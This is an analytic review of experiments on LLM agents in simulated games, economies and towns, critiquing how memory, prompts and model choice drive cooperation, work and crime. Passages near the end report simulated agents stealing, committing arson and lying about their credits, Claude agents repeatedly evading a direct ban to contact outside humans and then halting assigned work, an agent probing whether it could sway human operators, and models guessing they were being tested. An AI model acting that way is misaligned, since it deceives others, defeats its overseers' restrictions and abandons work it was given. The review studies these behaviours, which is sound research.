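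If a record of defection keeps an agent defecting, erasing it might restore cooperation. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their agents played 20 rounds, numbered from 0 to 19, against a program that always defected. At round 14, the researchers removed the opponent's defections from the record, cut the record to the last 3 or 7 rounds, or left it unchanged. They tested GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Half the agents received no history at any point.

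The table gives the change in the average cooperation rate from rounds 0–13 to rounds 14–19, in percentage points.

| Change to the record | Agents with a history | Agents without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Opponent's defections removed | −4.2 | −6.0 |
| Only the last 3 rounds kept | −7.0 | −1.7 |
| Only the last 7 rounds kept | −9.2 | −4.9 |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence of defection never restored cooperation and even worsened its collapse. Yet among agents with a history, cooperation fell most when the researchers left the record alone. It fell 6 points less when they removed the defections. This small apparent benefit could easily be chance, because cooperation also fell by up to 6 points among agents that had no record to erase.

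Much of the fall comes from including the first round in the earlier average. All the agents with a history cooperated in that round, before they had seen the opponent defect, which adds 7 percentage points to an average over 14 rounds. Without the first round, their cooperation rate was about 10% before the change and 9% after it.

The opponent had defected every time, so cutting the record to 3 or 7 rounds hardly changed its content. The lack of a clear effect therefore fits the finding from the invented records that content matters. This is weak support, though, because these agents already cooperated so rarely that a further decline would be hard to detect.

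Half the agents also wrote reflections, which stayed in the prompt after the researchers altered the record. With the altered record, cooperation fell by 8.3 points in agents that wrote reflections and by 2.7 in those that did not. Monoli and colleagues argue that an agent's own reasoning keeps it defecting after the evidence has gone. But the gap was almost as large when they did not alter the record (7.8 points compared with 2.9), so the difference does not show that reflections prevented a recovery. Fish and colleagues provided better evidence that an agent's notes affect its choices, because they replaced the notes and kept the market history the same.

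Agents with neither history nor reflections cooperated exactly half the time, both before and after round 14. Monoli and colleagues attribute this to the "helpful and cooperative" alignment of modern models. But two models that always cooperated and two that always defected would produce the same average, and the study tested no base models, which could have shown the effect of alignment.

### Selecting memories

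Agents in long simulations collect more memories than a prompt can usefully hold, so the scaffold has to choose among them. A widely used rule comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues simulated a town of 25 agents using GPT-3.5. Their scaffold stores what an agent sees and does as sentences in a long list called the memory stream. Before the agent acts, the scaffold gives every memory a score:

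score = a × recency + b × importance + c × relevance.

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six game days. The language model rates each new memory's importance from 1 to 10. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. A model turns the memory and the situation into lists of numbers, and the scaffold calculates the cosine of the angle between them.

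The scaffold then rescales each of the three measures so that the lowest value in the memory stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It puts the memories with the highest total scores into the prompt. Park and colleagues set the weights a, b and c to 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

Suppose Tom asks an agent to put money into a joint project, and the prompt has room for only one of the agent's three memories. The memories have these invented values.

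| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity to the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom kept profits that he had promised to share | 120 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Tom repaid a loan | 24 | 3 | 0.6 |
| The agent ate breakfast | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

After rescaling, the scores are as follows.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score with equal weights | Score with recency counted twice |
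|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2.00** | 2.00 |
| Repaid loan | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.81 | **2.57** |
| Breakfast | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With equal weights, the agent reads about the broken promise and has a reason to refuse. Doubling the weight on recency makes it read about the repaid loan instead, which gives it a reason to agree, even though Tom's behavior and the model are the same in both cases. Raising the weight from 1 to about 1.25 is enough to cause this switch.

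Retrieving a memory also makes it more likely to be retrieved again, because recency is measured from the last retrieval. If the agent reads about the broken promise today, it is more likely to read about it tomorrow. The scaffold periodically has the model draw general conclusions from retrieved memories and adds these "reflections" to the stream, so one bad experience could become a lasting opinion of Tom.

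The model's training can influence which memories the agent sees, because the model rates each memory's importance. If it had rated the broken promise 2 instead of 9, the repaid loan would have ranked above it even with equal weights. Two models could therefore receive different memories of the same events, and any difference in their cooperation could come from their contexts as well as their training. Using one fixed set of importance ratings for both models would avoid this.

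Park and colleagues wrote a paragraph about each agent in their town and entered it in the agent's memory stream before the simulation began. The paragraph about John Lin, a pharmacist, describes him as someone "who loves to help people". If he is kind to his neighbours, the reason may be this description rather than RLHF.

Other designers have kept the general idea but changed the rule. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of travel in cities, searches agents' memories by keyword, by meaning, and by place and time, with a separate weight for each kind of match. The agents in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), which host and attend social events, also use importance ratings and a weighted score.

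Experiments that change only the selection rule and measure cooperation seem to be very rare. *The Memory Curse* leaves selective forgetting and retrieval to future work. Showing an agent its latest rounds is a selection rule based only on recency, so the studies of history length cover one special case. The results with invented records make it likely that other rules would affect cooperation too. For example, if models rate betrayals as more important than routine cooperation, a scaffold that weights importance heavily could keep retrieving old betrayals and make agents less cooperative.

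This would be hard to test in a running simulation. Once a new rule led one agent to choose differently, the agents would have different events to remember, which would again mix the effects of selection and content.

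## Simulated economies in which agents choose how much to work

Most causal tests of language-model agents concern cooperation, but agents in simulated economies also decide how much to work. Unlike contributing to a public good, which costs the agent money, working earns a wage, so even a selfish agent may work a lot. How much it should work depends on what it gives up by working, and in some simulations the agent is never told that it gives up anything.

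### Wages and the cost of effort

Suppose a worker earns w dollars an hour, works h hours a week and spends all the money. Economists describe what such a worker wants with a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the worker prefers. A simple example is

utility = w × h − 0.25 × h².

The first term is the worker's consumption. The second is the cost of effort in dollars, which rises with the square of hours because each extra hour is more tiring than the last. Utility is highest when the pay for a little more work equals the added cost of effort, which happens at h = 2w. The worker therefore does best by working 40 hours at a wage of $20 and 50 hours at $25. At $20, a 41st hour would earn $20 but cost $20.25 in effort.

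Suppose a prompt gives the wage but never mentions tiredness or free time. The second term disappears, so every extra hour is a gain and the best choice at either wage is the longest week allowed. A model that takes the prompt literally should choose that week, while one playing a human worker should infer the missing preferences from what it knows about people and might choose 40 hours. Both answers are reasonable because the prompt doesn't specify what the agent values.

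Choosing 40 hours doesn't prove that a model values leisure, either. If it chooses 40 hours at both wages, the formula can explain its choices only if the penalty for effort is 25% higher at the higher wage. The model may just be repeating the usual working week. But some people would also work the same hours at both wages, because extra money matters less to them as their income grows.

### One month in EconAgent

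Li and colleagues published a complete monthly prompt from EconAgent, their simulated economy of 100 households. The prompt is for an agent named Adam Mills, a 40-year-old in New York, and includes facts about his finances.

| Item | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Job and wage | Professional athlete, $84,144.58 if he works this month, which is less than last month |
| Tax | $28,216.98 paid last month, with rates from 10% to 37% |
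| Redistribution | $6,351.29 received, an equal share of all tax revenue |
| Spending | $49,825.69 last month |
| Prices | $135.82 on average for essential goods, after a fall |
| Savings | $12,456.42, at 3% interest |

The prompt then includes questions about how willing Adam is to work this month, given his living costs, his aspirations and economic trends, and how much he plans to spend. The model outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.02, for his willingness to work and the share of his savings and income that he will spend on essential goods.

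Under the tax rates in the prompt, Adam would keep about $55,900 of his wage. If he stayed at home, he would lose all of it and gain nothing described in the prompt, which contains no reference to rest, family or illness.

In EconAgent, a household with a willingness to work of 0.9 has a 90% chance of working a full month of 168 hours and a 10% chance of not working at all. The simulation has no firms that could refuse to hire a household, so the unemployment rate depends only on the households' willingness to work and on chance. The annual rate was generally between 2% and 12%, which implies an average willingness of about 0.88 to 0.98. If every household always answered 0.94, about 6% would be out of work in a typical month, and each would then read that it had become unemployed.

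Wages and prices respond to these decisions. If households want more goods than the economy has, wages rise by up to 5% and prices by up to 10%, and the agent sees the change in its next prompt. Its memory also includes the previous month's conversation, including its own answers. In the quarterly reflection, the agent is prompted to draw conclusions about the markets for labour, goods and savings.

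Li and colleagues later gave one agent its conversations from the year with the highest unemployment and asked it to explain its decisions. It replied that it had become slightly less willing to work because falling wages had reduced its expected income. The model may have invented this explanation, but it fits the information in its prompts.

### Baselines and missing parts

Li and colleagues compared their agents with older kinds of simulated household. Some followed a fixed rule, in which the probability of working was

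(expected monthly wage / (savings × (1 + interest rate)))^0.1.

At an interest rate of 3%, a household with one month's wages saved works almost every month, while one with ten months' wages saved works 79% of the time. The rule therefore makes richer households work less, as they might if they valued free time.

Another baseline, AI-Economist, used a small neural network that Li and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a utility that rose with savings and consumption and fell with labour. About 46% of the households it controlled were out of work, and Li and colleagues left this figure out of their chart because they considered it unreasonable. But AI-Economist was the only agent in the comparison with an explicit penalty for working, and a smaller penalty would probably have made it work more. The gap between its work rate and that of the language-model agents may therefore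 reflect the different goals as much as the different kinds of model.

The language-model agents produced a steadier economy than the other methods. After the third year, their inflation stayed between −5% and 5%, while inflation under the other methods sometimes passed 20%. Wages also grew more slowly when unemployment was high, as economists expect. These results suggest that the simulation is realistic, but they don't explain why its agents work so much.

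Li and colleagues also simulated ten years with parts of the agent removed. Without the perception module, which supplies the personal profiles and describes changes in the economy, unemployment barely changed over the ten years. Without the quarterly reflection, inflation came close to 15% in the first three years. The model was the same throughout, so the missing context must have caused these differences. They did not separately test the sentence about becoming unemployed, or add one about the value of free time.

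The prompts for the months after March 2020 included a sentence about COVID-19 saying that the federal government had declared a national emergency, and simulated unemployment rose sharply. No firms had closed, so the agents must have reported less willingness to work. GPT-3.5's training text probably covered the job losses of 2020, and the model may have reproduced that outcome.

All these results come from a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the work rates may not apply to current models.

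### Giving labour a cost

Before Agent Bazaar, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, built a simulation in which work does have a cost. In most of their experiments, 100 workers chose between 0 and 100 hours of labour a week, with 40 as the default, while another agent set their taxes. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made all the decisions. In the simpler version, a worker's utility is

(z^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − ψ × l^δ,

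where z is income after tax and l is hours of labour. The number η sets how quickly extra income loses its value, while ψ and δ set the cost of labour.

If s is a worker's income per hour and there are no taxes, the best number of hours satisfies

l^(δ − 1 + η) = s^(1−η) / (ψδ).

Better-paid workers should work longer if η is below 1 and less if it is above 1. If η is exactly 1, pay should not affect their hours. The researchers choose these numbers, so the right amount of work doesn't depend on the model's training.

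The scaffold also helps the workers find the best answer. In one example, a worker reads that reducing its labour reduced its utility and that it should therefore work more than 10 hours. A model can get close to the best answer by following such messages, without weighing income against effort itself. After a change in taxes, workers usually needed about 120 steps to adjust. When Karten and colleagues compared models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o came closer than Llama to the highest possible social welfare. This comparison measures how well the models optimise rather than how much they like to work.

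Some workers' profiles also suggest how much they should work. The entrepreneur's and restaurant owner's profiles both include working "60+ hours a week", and the nurse's includes long shifts, overtime and the risk of burnout. If the entrepreneur works longer than the others, the reason could be its profile, its pay or the feedback.

In *From Heard to Lived Opinions*, Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) used the same Llama model for 20 households that chose low, medium or high labour and consumption. In the prompt, they told the households that consuming would make them happy, and described what work required in one sentence: "You only spend your time to work, no additional resource is required." They added that people who are struggling financially should generally work hard.

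Poorer households mostly chose high labour. To find out whether the advice to work hard was responsible, Hashimoto and colleagues removed it and ran the simulation 30 more times. They measured labour choices by

(number of high choices − number of low choices) / (number of high choices + number of low choices).

For poorer households, the measure fell only from 0.682 to 0.644, which means that the share of high choices, leaving out medium ones, fell from 84% to 82%. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes mainly from economic feedback in the simulation and that the advice only strengthens it.

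The test shows that this one sentence was not the main cause. But poorer households still read that their income was below average and that consuming more would make them happy. The model could have learned from ordinary text that people in this position work hard. If so, it would choose high labour whether or not the simulation had made them poor. Giving some households a false description of their finances would help separate the two explanations.

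Richer households were only slightly less eager to work. Their measure was −0.086, so about 46% of their high or low choices were still for high labour. A household with plenty of money has little reason to choose high labour if it values free time, but the prompt gave these households almost no reason to value it.

### What the menu allows

Households in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation had no option to stop working. "Low" labour meant 4 to 5 units and "high" meant 6 to 7, so even the household that worked least supplied more than half as much labour as the one that worked most.

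*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) simulated 1,000 Chinese workers over five years as AI changed their jobs. It restricted the agents in a different way, by giving them a short list of choices. An employed worker answered with one word: Resist (stay in the job), Migrate (change occupation), Upgrade (learn new skills) or Exit (leave work). An unemployed worker chose Seek or Remain.

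Workers could not ask for shorter hours, so the only way to get more free time was to choose Exit and give up the whole wage. Employment fell from 935 to 926 workers over the five years. Since the simulation's rules laid off 3% of workers each year and only 57% of job searches succeeded, very few workers can have chosen to leave. That could reflect a strong preference for work or just the lack of a more moderate option.

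The names of the options may matter too. "Upgrade" sounds like an improvement, while "Resist" is an odd name for keeping one's job. Language models can respond strongly to such words, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found with "Cooperate". Hu and colleagues repeated the simulation with four models, and the wage gap widened with all of them. But every model was given the same option names, so the consistent result doesn't rule out an effect of the names.

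They also ran simulations in which workers chose at random. With AI affecting jobs, the top tenth of earners ended with 7.3 times the average wage of the bottom tenth when a model made the choices, and 5.7 times when the choices were random. The model's choices therefore led to a wider wage gap than random ones, although random choices are not neutral either. The table shows how much an agent would work in each simulation if it picked every answer with equal probability.

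| Simulation | Possible answers | Result of random answers | Can agents reduce their hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.02 | Works in 50% of months | No, they work 168 hours or none |
| Karten and colleagues | 0 to 100 hours a week | 50 hours a week | Yes |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Low, medium or high | 5.5 units on a scale from 4 to 7 | Yes, but not below 4 units |
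| Hu and colleagues | Resist, Migrate, Upgrade or Exit | Leaves work in 25% of choices | No |

A model with no preference about work, answering at random, would be out of work half the time in EconAgent and would work ten hours more than the default in *LLM Economist*. It would look lazy in the first and hardworking in the second, so a work rate is hard to interpret without knowing what random answers would produce.

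### Why agents might work so much

Assistant training is one possible cause of high work rates. Developers train chat models to carry out users' tasks, and a model may treat a question about its willingness to work as another request for help. If so, the base model should be less willing to work than its post-trained version, given the same prompt.

The job role could have the same effect without assistant training. Text about professional athletes and entrepreneurs mostly describes people who work, so a base model continuing such a description might also choose to work. Changing the job while keeping the wage fixed would show how much the role matters.

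A simpler explanation is that the agents read about wages and expenses but not about any value of leisure, so they have no stated reason to stay at home. This also makes it hard to attribute high work rates to training, since a selfish agent that cared only about money would answer 1 in Adam Mills's position.

Once an agent is working at a high rate, its memory of past work can keep the rate high. An EconAgent household that answered 0.96 last month can see that answer and may repeat it, while a household that did not work reads about its unemployment. Either record encourages the agent to work this month, whatever made it willing to work in the first place. Last month's conversation is always in the agent's context, so the scaffold doesn't need to search a long list of memories.

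These causes can also combine, for instance if post-training makes a model follow its job role more closely.

### Experiments that vary the work

Some recent experiments make models do real tasks instead of imagining a job. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between a task and a version with twice as many items, then had to do the one they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues.

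Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the expected answers were equally long. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models. This is evidence against the idea that assistant training makes models take on as much work as they can. But Wang and colleagues offered no wage for the longer version, so the experiment doesn't show how much a wage would affect a model's choice.

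They also looked for a preference for "leisure". They let models choose what to write about, then created questions that would prompt similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all the other kinds. The models had to answer one question in each pair, so this is a preference for one kind of work over another.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, because developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks. Post-training could still be a cause, since it can have effects that nobody rewarded. This seems to have happened when Nemotron became more cooperative after being trained to follow instructions. To test this, researchers would have to give the same choices to a base model and its later checkpoints.

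Offering models money seems to have no effect on how well they perform. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on tasks that economists use to measure human effort. Average accuracy was 68.1% with standard instructions and 68.6% with a monetary incentive. When the models played the role of a human, accuracy was 68.6% with or without the incentive. The study concludes that models always exert maximum effort. But accuracy depends on ability as well as effort, and a model that will do a task without pay may still choose a shorter one when it can.

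Agents do respond to incentives in games where effort has a stated cost. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) examines whether an agent will make a costly effort that mainly benefits a teammate, and varies the share of the benefit that the agent keeps. If the effort costs 3 points and produces 10, a selfish agent should make it only when its share is more than 30%, while a more generous agent would accept less. The study also describes an earlier experiment by Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in which models that deliberated more came closer to the level of effort that economic theory predicts. In both studies, the cost of effort gives agents a reason to hold back that Adam Mills lacks.

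Working conditions can change what agents write about work. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reports an experiment of 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each summarised a technical document as "Worker C" in a team of four. A manager quickly accepted the work of half the agents and made the others revise adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's tone and whether low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

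In a survey afterwards, agents that had gone through the repeated revisions expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy. The shift was small, about 2% to 5% on a 1-to-7 scale, and differences in pay and treatment had no large effect. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves. Copies that read notes from overworked agents also expressed less faith in the system, even though their own work was easy. The record of past work must have affected their answers, since the models' weights had not changed. But the researchers measured opinions, not effort, and left it to future studies to test whether such agents would shirk.

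None of these experiments isolates the effect of RLHF on how much agents work. They vary the task, the pay or the instructions, and those that compare models don't compare successive checkpoints of the same one. Liu and colleagues compared base, SFT and aligned checkpoints on cooperation, but I know of no similar comparison for labour supply, so the claim that RLHF makes simulated workers industrious remains untested.

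## Simulated societies that differ only in the model

Some researchers keep the rules and scaffold of a simulated society fixed and change only the model that runs its agents. Any consistent difference between the societies must then come from the model. One town of agents may live in peace while another dies out within days. But models differ in much more than their RLHF.

### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a natural resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what the others caught and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons is left, the fish population never recovers.

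If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the stock recovers fully every month and each agent ends the year with 120 tons. If each tries to catch 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third month, having caught only 32 tons each in total. Even selfish agents therefore have a reason to agree on a limit.

Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the fish with grass for sheep or with clean water in a river that factories pollute. Every model received the same instructions, which the researchers wrote to avoid suggesting either greed or cooperation. They ran each model 15 times, five times per version.

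| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Average survival (months) | Average gain per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 of 15 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

Llama 3 70B used up the resource in the first month of every run, although it cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked it only for an action. A model that reliably chooses an action called "Cooperate" can still deplete a shared resource.

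All these models had gone through post-training, so post-training alone was clearly not enough to make a model preserve the resource. The differences between them may have more to do with ability than with generosity. Piatti and colleagues gave each model separate test questions about the simulation. Models that more often chose a sustainable catch when tested alone also lasted longer in the group (R² = 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). This strong relationship is unsurprising because the test is so close to the main task. But models also lasted longer if they did better on simple questions about how the resource changes (R² = 0.69), which have nothing to do with caring about others.

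Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the sustainable amount and said the resource would shrink if everyone took more than that. This extended survival by an average of 4 months. They based the sentence on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. However, the sentence also gave the agents a number they would otherwise have had to calculate. Testing a sentence that gave only that number would show how much of the improvement came from the moral idea.

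Conversation also limited overuse of the resource, which rose by about 22% when the researchers removed discussions from the runs with the four best models. The weights were the same with and without discussion, so some of the restraint in the main results came from what the agents told each other. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their survival rates can't be used to predict how current models would do.

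### Four models, five towns

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe a longer and much less restricted simulation, built by a company that develops AI agents. They ran five towns for 15 days, each with the same ten roles, such as explorer, conflict mediator and resource strategist. In four of the towns, all ten agents used the same model, and in the fifth they used a mixture of models.

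The agents have a strong reason to work, because their energy falls constantly and they die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents present their achievements to their neighbours, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. Over 120 software tools let them move around, send messages, write blogs, propose laws, punch each other and set fire to buildings. A proposal becomes law with 70% of the vote.

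The table's figures for survivors and new laws come from Akkil and colleagues, and its crime figures come from Emergence AI's other account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 0 |
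| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |

Gemini's and Grok's towns both had roughly 4.6 crimes per agent per day. Gemini's total was far higher because Grok's town lasted only about four days. All ten of Gemini's residents survived at that rate, so violence alone can't explain why Grok's town died out.

A low crime rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents are cooperating. In GPT-5-mini's town, agents hardly harmed each other, but they also cast no votes and neglected the actions they needed to stay alive. They might have been poor at planning with so many tools, or too passive to look after themselves. In either case, we would not learn much about how the model values other agents' welfare.

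Claude's town also looks less virtuous when fraud is counted. The company used a language model to flag possible lies in all five towns and checked the flags against records of each agent's credits. Claude's town had the most confirmed cases of one kind of fraud that a ranking based only on crimes would miss. In 18 cases, an agent told a neighbour that it had no credits and needed help while it still had some, compared with 4 in Grok's town and 3 in Gemini's. The count exaggerates the number of separate lies, because a false appeal to five neighbours counts as five cases. A town that survives also has more time for fraud.

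### What the agents read

The prompt gives inconsistent instructions about crime. It tells agents to keep up their "influence" and lists punching and intimidation as ways to do so, but also says that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool calls arson an extreme crime and reserves the tool for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator's role includes physical confrontation, and the intelligence specialist is told to take what it can. Some models may have treated the prohibitions as binding and others as part of a story in which characters sometimes break the law. If so, the towns differed partly in how the models interpreted the instructions.

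The towns also differed in a few ways besides the model. Each agent's prompt named the model that powered its "brain", so an agent in Claude's town could read that it was Claude. A model that has learned from its training text how Claude is supposed to behave might act accordingly. Researchers could test this by telling some agents the wrong name. Akkil and colleagues also used each supplier's default settings for the context window and for temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and they ran Grok in a version without reasoning. The lack of reasoning could matter because, in Li and Shirado's experiments, written reasoning alone changed how much a model cooperated.

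### The same model in different company

Replacing the model in a whole town changes each agent and all nine of its neighbours at once. The mixed town helps separate the effect of an agent's own model from the effect of its neighbours' models, because agents with different models lived there under the same conditions. The table shows offences as a share of all actions.

| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town |
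|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's rate was 4.6 points higher than Claude's when each model had a town to itself, but only about 0.4 points higher when their agents shared one. The gap between Gemini and Claude shrank much less, from 5.3 points to about 4.2.

The company's public account gives more attention to Claude, whose agents committed no crimes in their own town but did in the mixed one. There were three offences in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, a risk researcher called Kade. On the tenth day, after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the public library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, built a brick monument to agents that had died.

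Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But Kade may have had the same tendency to retaliate after serious provocation in both towns. The tendency would never have shown in Claude's own town, where nobody burned anything down. On this reading, the neighbours would have provoked Kade without changing what it considered acceptable. One test for a change in norms is whether Kade also began to steal from agents that had done it no harm, and in this run it didn't.

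The Claude agents behaved more honestly in the mixed town than in their own. Fraud was most common in Claude's own town, but none of the 12 lies the company confirmed in the mixed town came from a Claude agent. The mixed town had only two Claude agents, so this could easily be chance.

The fall in Grok's rate is much larger and harder to explain. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the restraining influence of a mostly peaceful population. This explanation is partly circular, because three of the eight peaceful residents were the Grok agents themselves. Alternatively, Grok agents may provoke each other. In their own town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, the victim hit back at once, and theft and threats followed about an hour later. In the mixed town, small early differences in who met whom might have prevented such a chain. But the Grok agents there also had many offences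 to retaliate for, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 in the researchers' breakdown.

That breakdown also shows large differences between agents with the same model in the same town. Among the three Gemini agents, the offence rate was 7.8% for Flora, 3.1% for Mira and 0.6% for Anchor. Anchor's rate was the lowest even though it was the conflict mediator, the role that explicitly called for physical confrontation, but that rate is based on only about 500 actions. Akkil and colleagues argue that offences follow the model, not the role, because the risk researcher's rate was 0.07% with Claude and 3.6% with Grok. However, the Claude agent was in the mixed town and the Grok agent was in Grok's own town, so their neighbours differed as well as their models.

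The crime counts are uncertain. The breakdown lists 237 offences in the mixed town, while the company's other account gives 352 crimes. The breakdown also includes Kade's threat, although its definition covers only punches, thefts and arson. Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues think might reflect growing restraint. But Emergence AI reports that seven of the ten agents had died by then, which would by itself reduce crime.

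In an earlier experiment, Piatti and colleagues kept the model the same but changed who was in the group. They let four GPT-4o agents manage a resource for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and not care about the others. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a lot at first, then cut back after talking to the others. All five agents had the same weights, so one agent's instructions and the history it had missed were enough to make the group less likely to last.

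### A second round with newer models

The company started a second round on 29 June 2026, according to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026). Seven simulations each used a different model: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. An eighth used a mix of models. All eight began with the same ten profiles, town and tools.

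Inc. Russia reports that Grok's town again died out on the fourth day, this time because all ten agents ran out of energy. This is the closest thing to a replication across the two rounds, since a different version of Grok failed at about the same time. It suggests that Grok is poorly suited to this scaffold, perhaps simply because it tends to spend credits too quickly.

Living with other models again changed how some agents behaved. Some that had committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful or unwanted acts a day when living only with agents of the same model almost stopped in the mixed town. The Grok agents committed violent or illegal acts more often than the others there, whereas the Gemini agents had been by far the worst in the first round. It is impossible to tell why the order changed, because the agents' neighbours, the model versions and the course of events all differed between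 the rounds.

### Agents that know where they are

In the first round, the prompt introduced each agent as an advanced AI agent in an "agent civilization", so the agents had little need to discover that their world was artificial. Emergence AI still reports that agents showed an awareness of the simulation's limits that nobody had programmed. For example, an agent called Mira tested whether its posts on a public billboard could influence the human operators.

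In the second round, according to Inc. Russia, Claude's agents studied their town's economy, concluded that they needed help from people outside the simulation and set up public channels to reach them. Four real people replied. The agents kept trying to reach outsiders through four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in their instructions. When the researchers closed the channels, the agents decided that further work was pointless and took a vow of silence. Their messages to each other fell by about 81%, although their instructions were to keep working.

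An agent that thinks it is playing a game may see arson as a legitimate move, while one that suspects a safety test may behave especially well. Two models could therefore commit different numbers of crimes because they interpret the situation differently, even if they would behave alike in a real town. Such suspicions may be common. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) reports a review of 576 simulations in which models could guess the purpose of the study 65.2% of the time. Some of the group behaviour disappeared or reversed when the simulations were rerun.

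### Chance and the number of runs

In the first round, the company ran each kind of town "several" times but published figures from only one run of each. It says the numbers varied between runs but the general outcome did not, so the collapse of Grok's town was probably not a fluke. Without figures from the other runs, though, nobody can calculate how much the crime rates vary by chance. In the second round, the company ran each town only once, and according to Inc. Russia, the researchers warned that the results can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

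A single GovSim run can be misleading. GPT-4o preserved the resource in 8 of its 15 runs, so any one run was about equally likely to end in success or collapse. Even with 15 runs, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's survival rate would be about 30% to 75% if the runs were independent, a range that includes the rates of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

Ten agents in a town do not make up for having only one run, because they all live through the same events. A chance punch early in the run can stay in their memories and affect how all of them behave for days.

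### What a change of model changes

If many more runs confirmed every difference between the towns, researchers would know that the scaffold and rules alone don't determine how a society turns out. They still wouldn't know which properties of the models mattered. The towns' models come from different companies, unlike the checkpoints that Liu and colleagues compared within each family, so RLHF is only one of many possible differences between them.

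Akkil and colleagues are inconsistent about how much their comparison can show. When they define their measure of crime, they write that a high count under identical rules indicates a tendency in the model rather than an effect of its environment. Yet Grok's crime rate fell about tenfold in the mixed town, which had the same rules but different neighbours. When they discuss limitations, they more cautiously describe the results as illustrations rather than causal claims about the models.

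The results count against a simple version of the RLHF explanation, in which training on human preferences makes any model cooperative. Gemini 3 Flash is also a commercial assistant, yet its agents committed hundreds of crimes. Differences between the companies' preference training might still explain the contrast with Claude, but testing this would require a base model or a checkpoint from before that training, and no town used one.

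## An experiment that would separate the causes

No study in the earlier sections varied training, wording, history and retrieval together. Researchers could do so with a factorial experiment, a standard design in which they choose a few settings for each possible cause and test every combination. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) trace the design to crop trials in the 1840s at Rothamsted, an English research station, in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. The statistician Ronald Fisher later argued that experimenters rarely know whether one cause acts independently of the others, and can never find out by varying causes one at a time.

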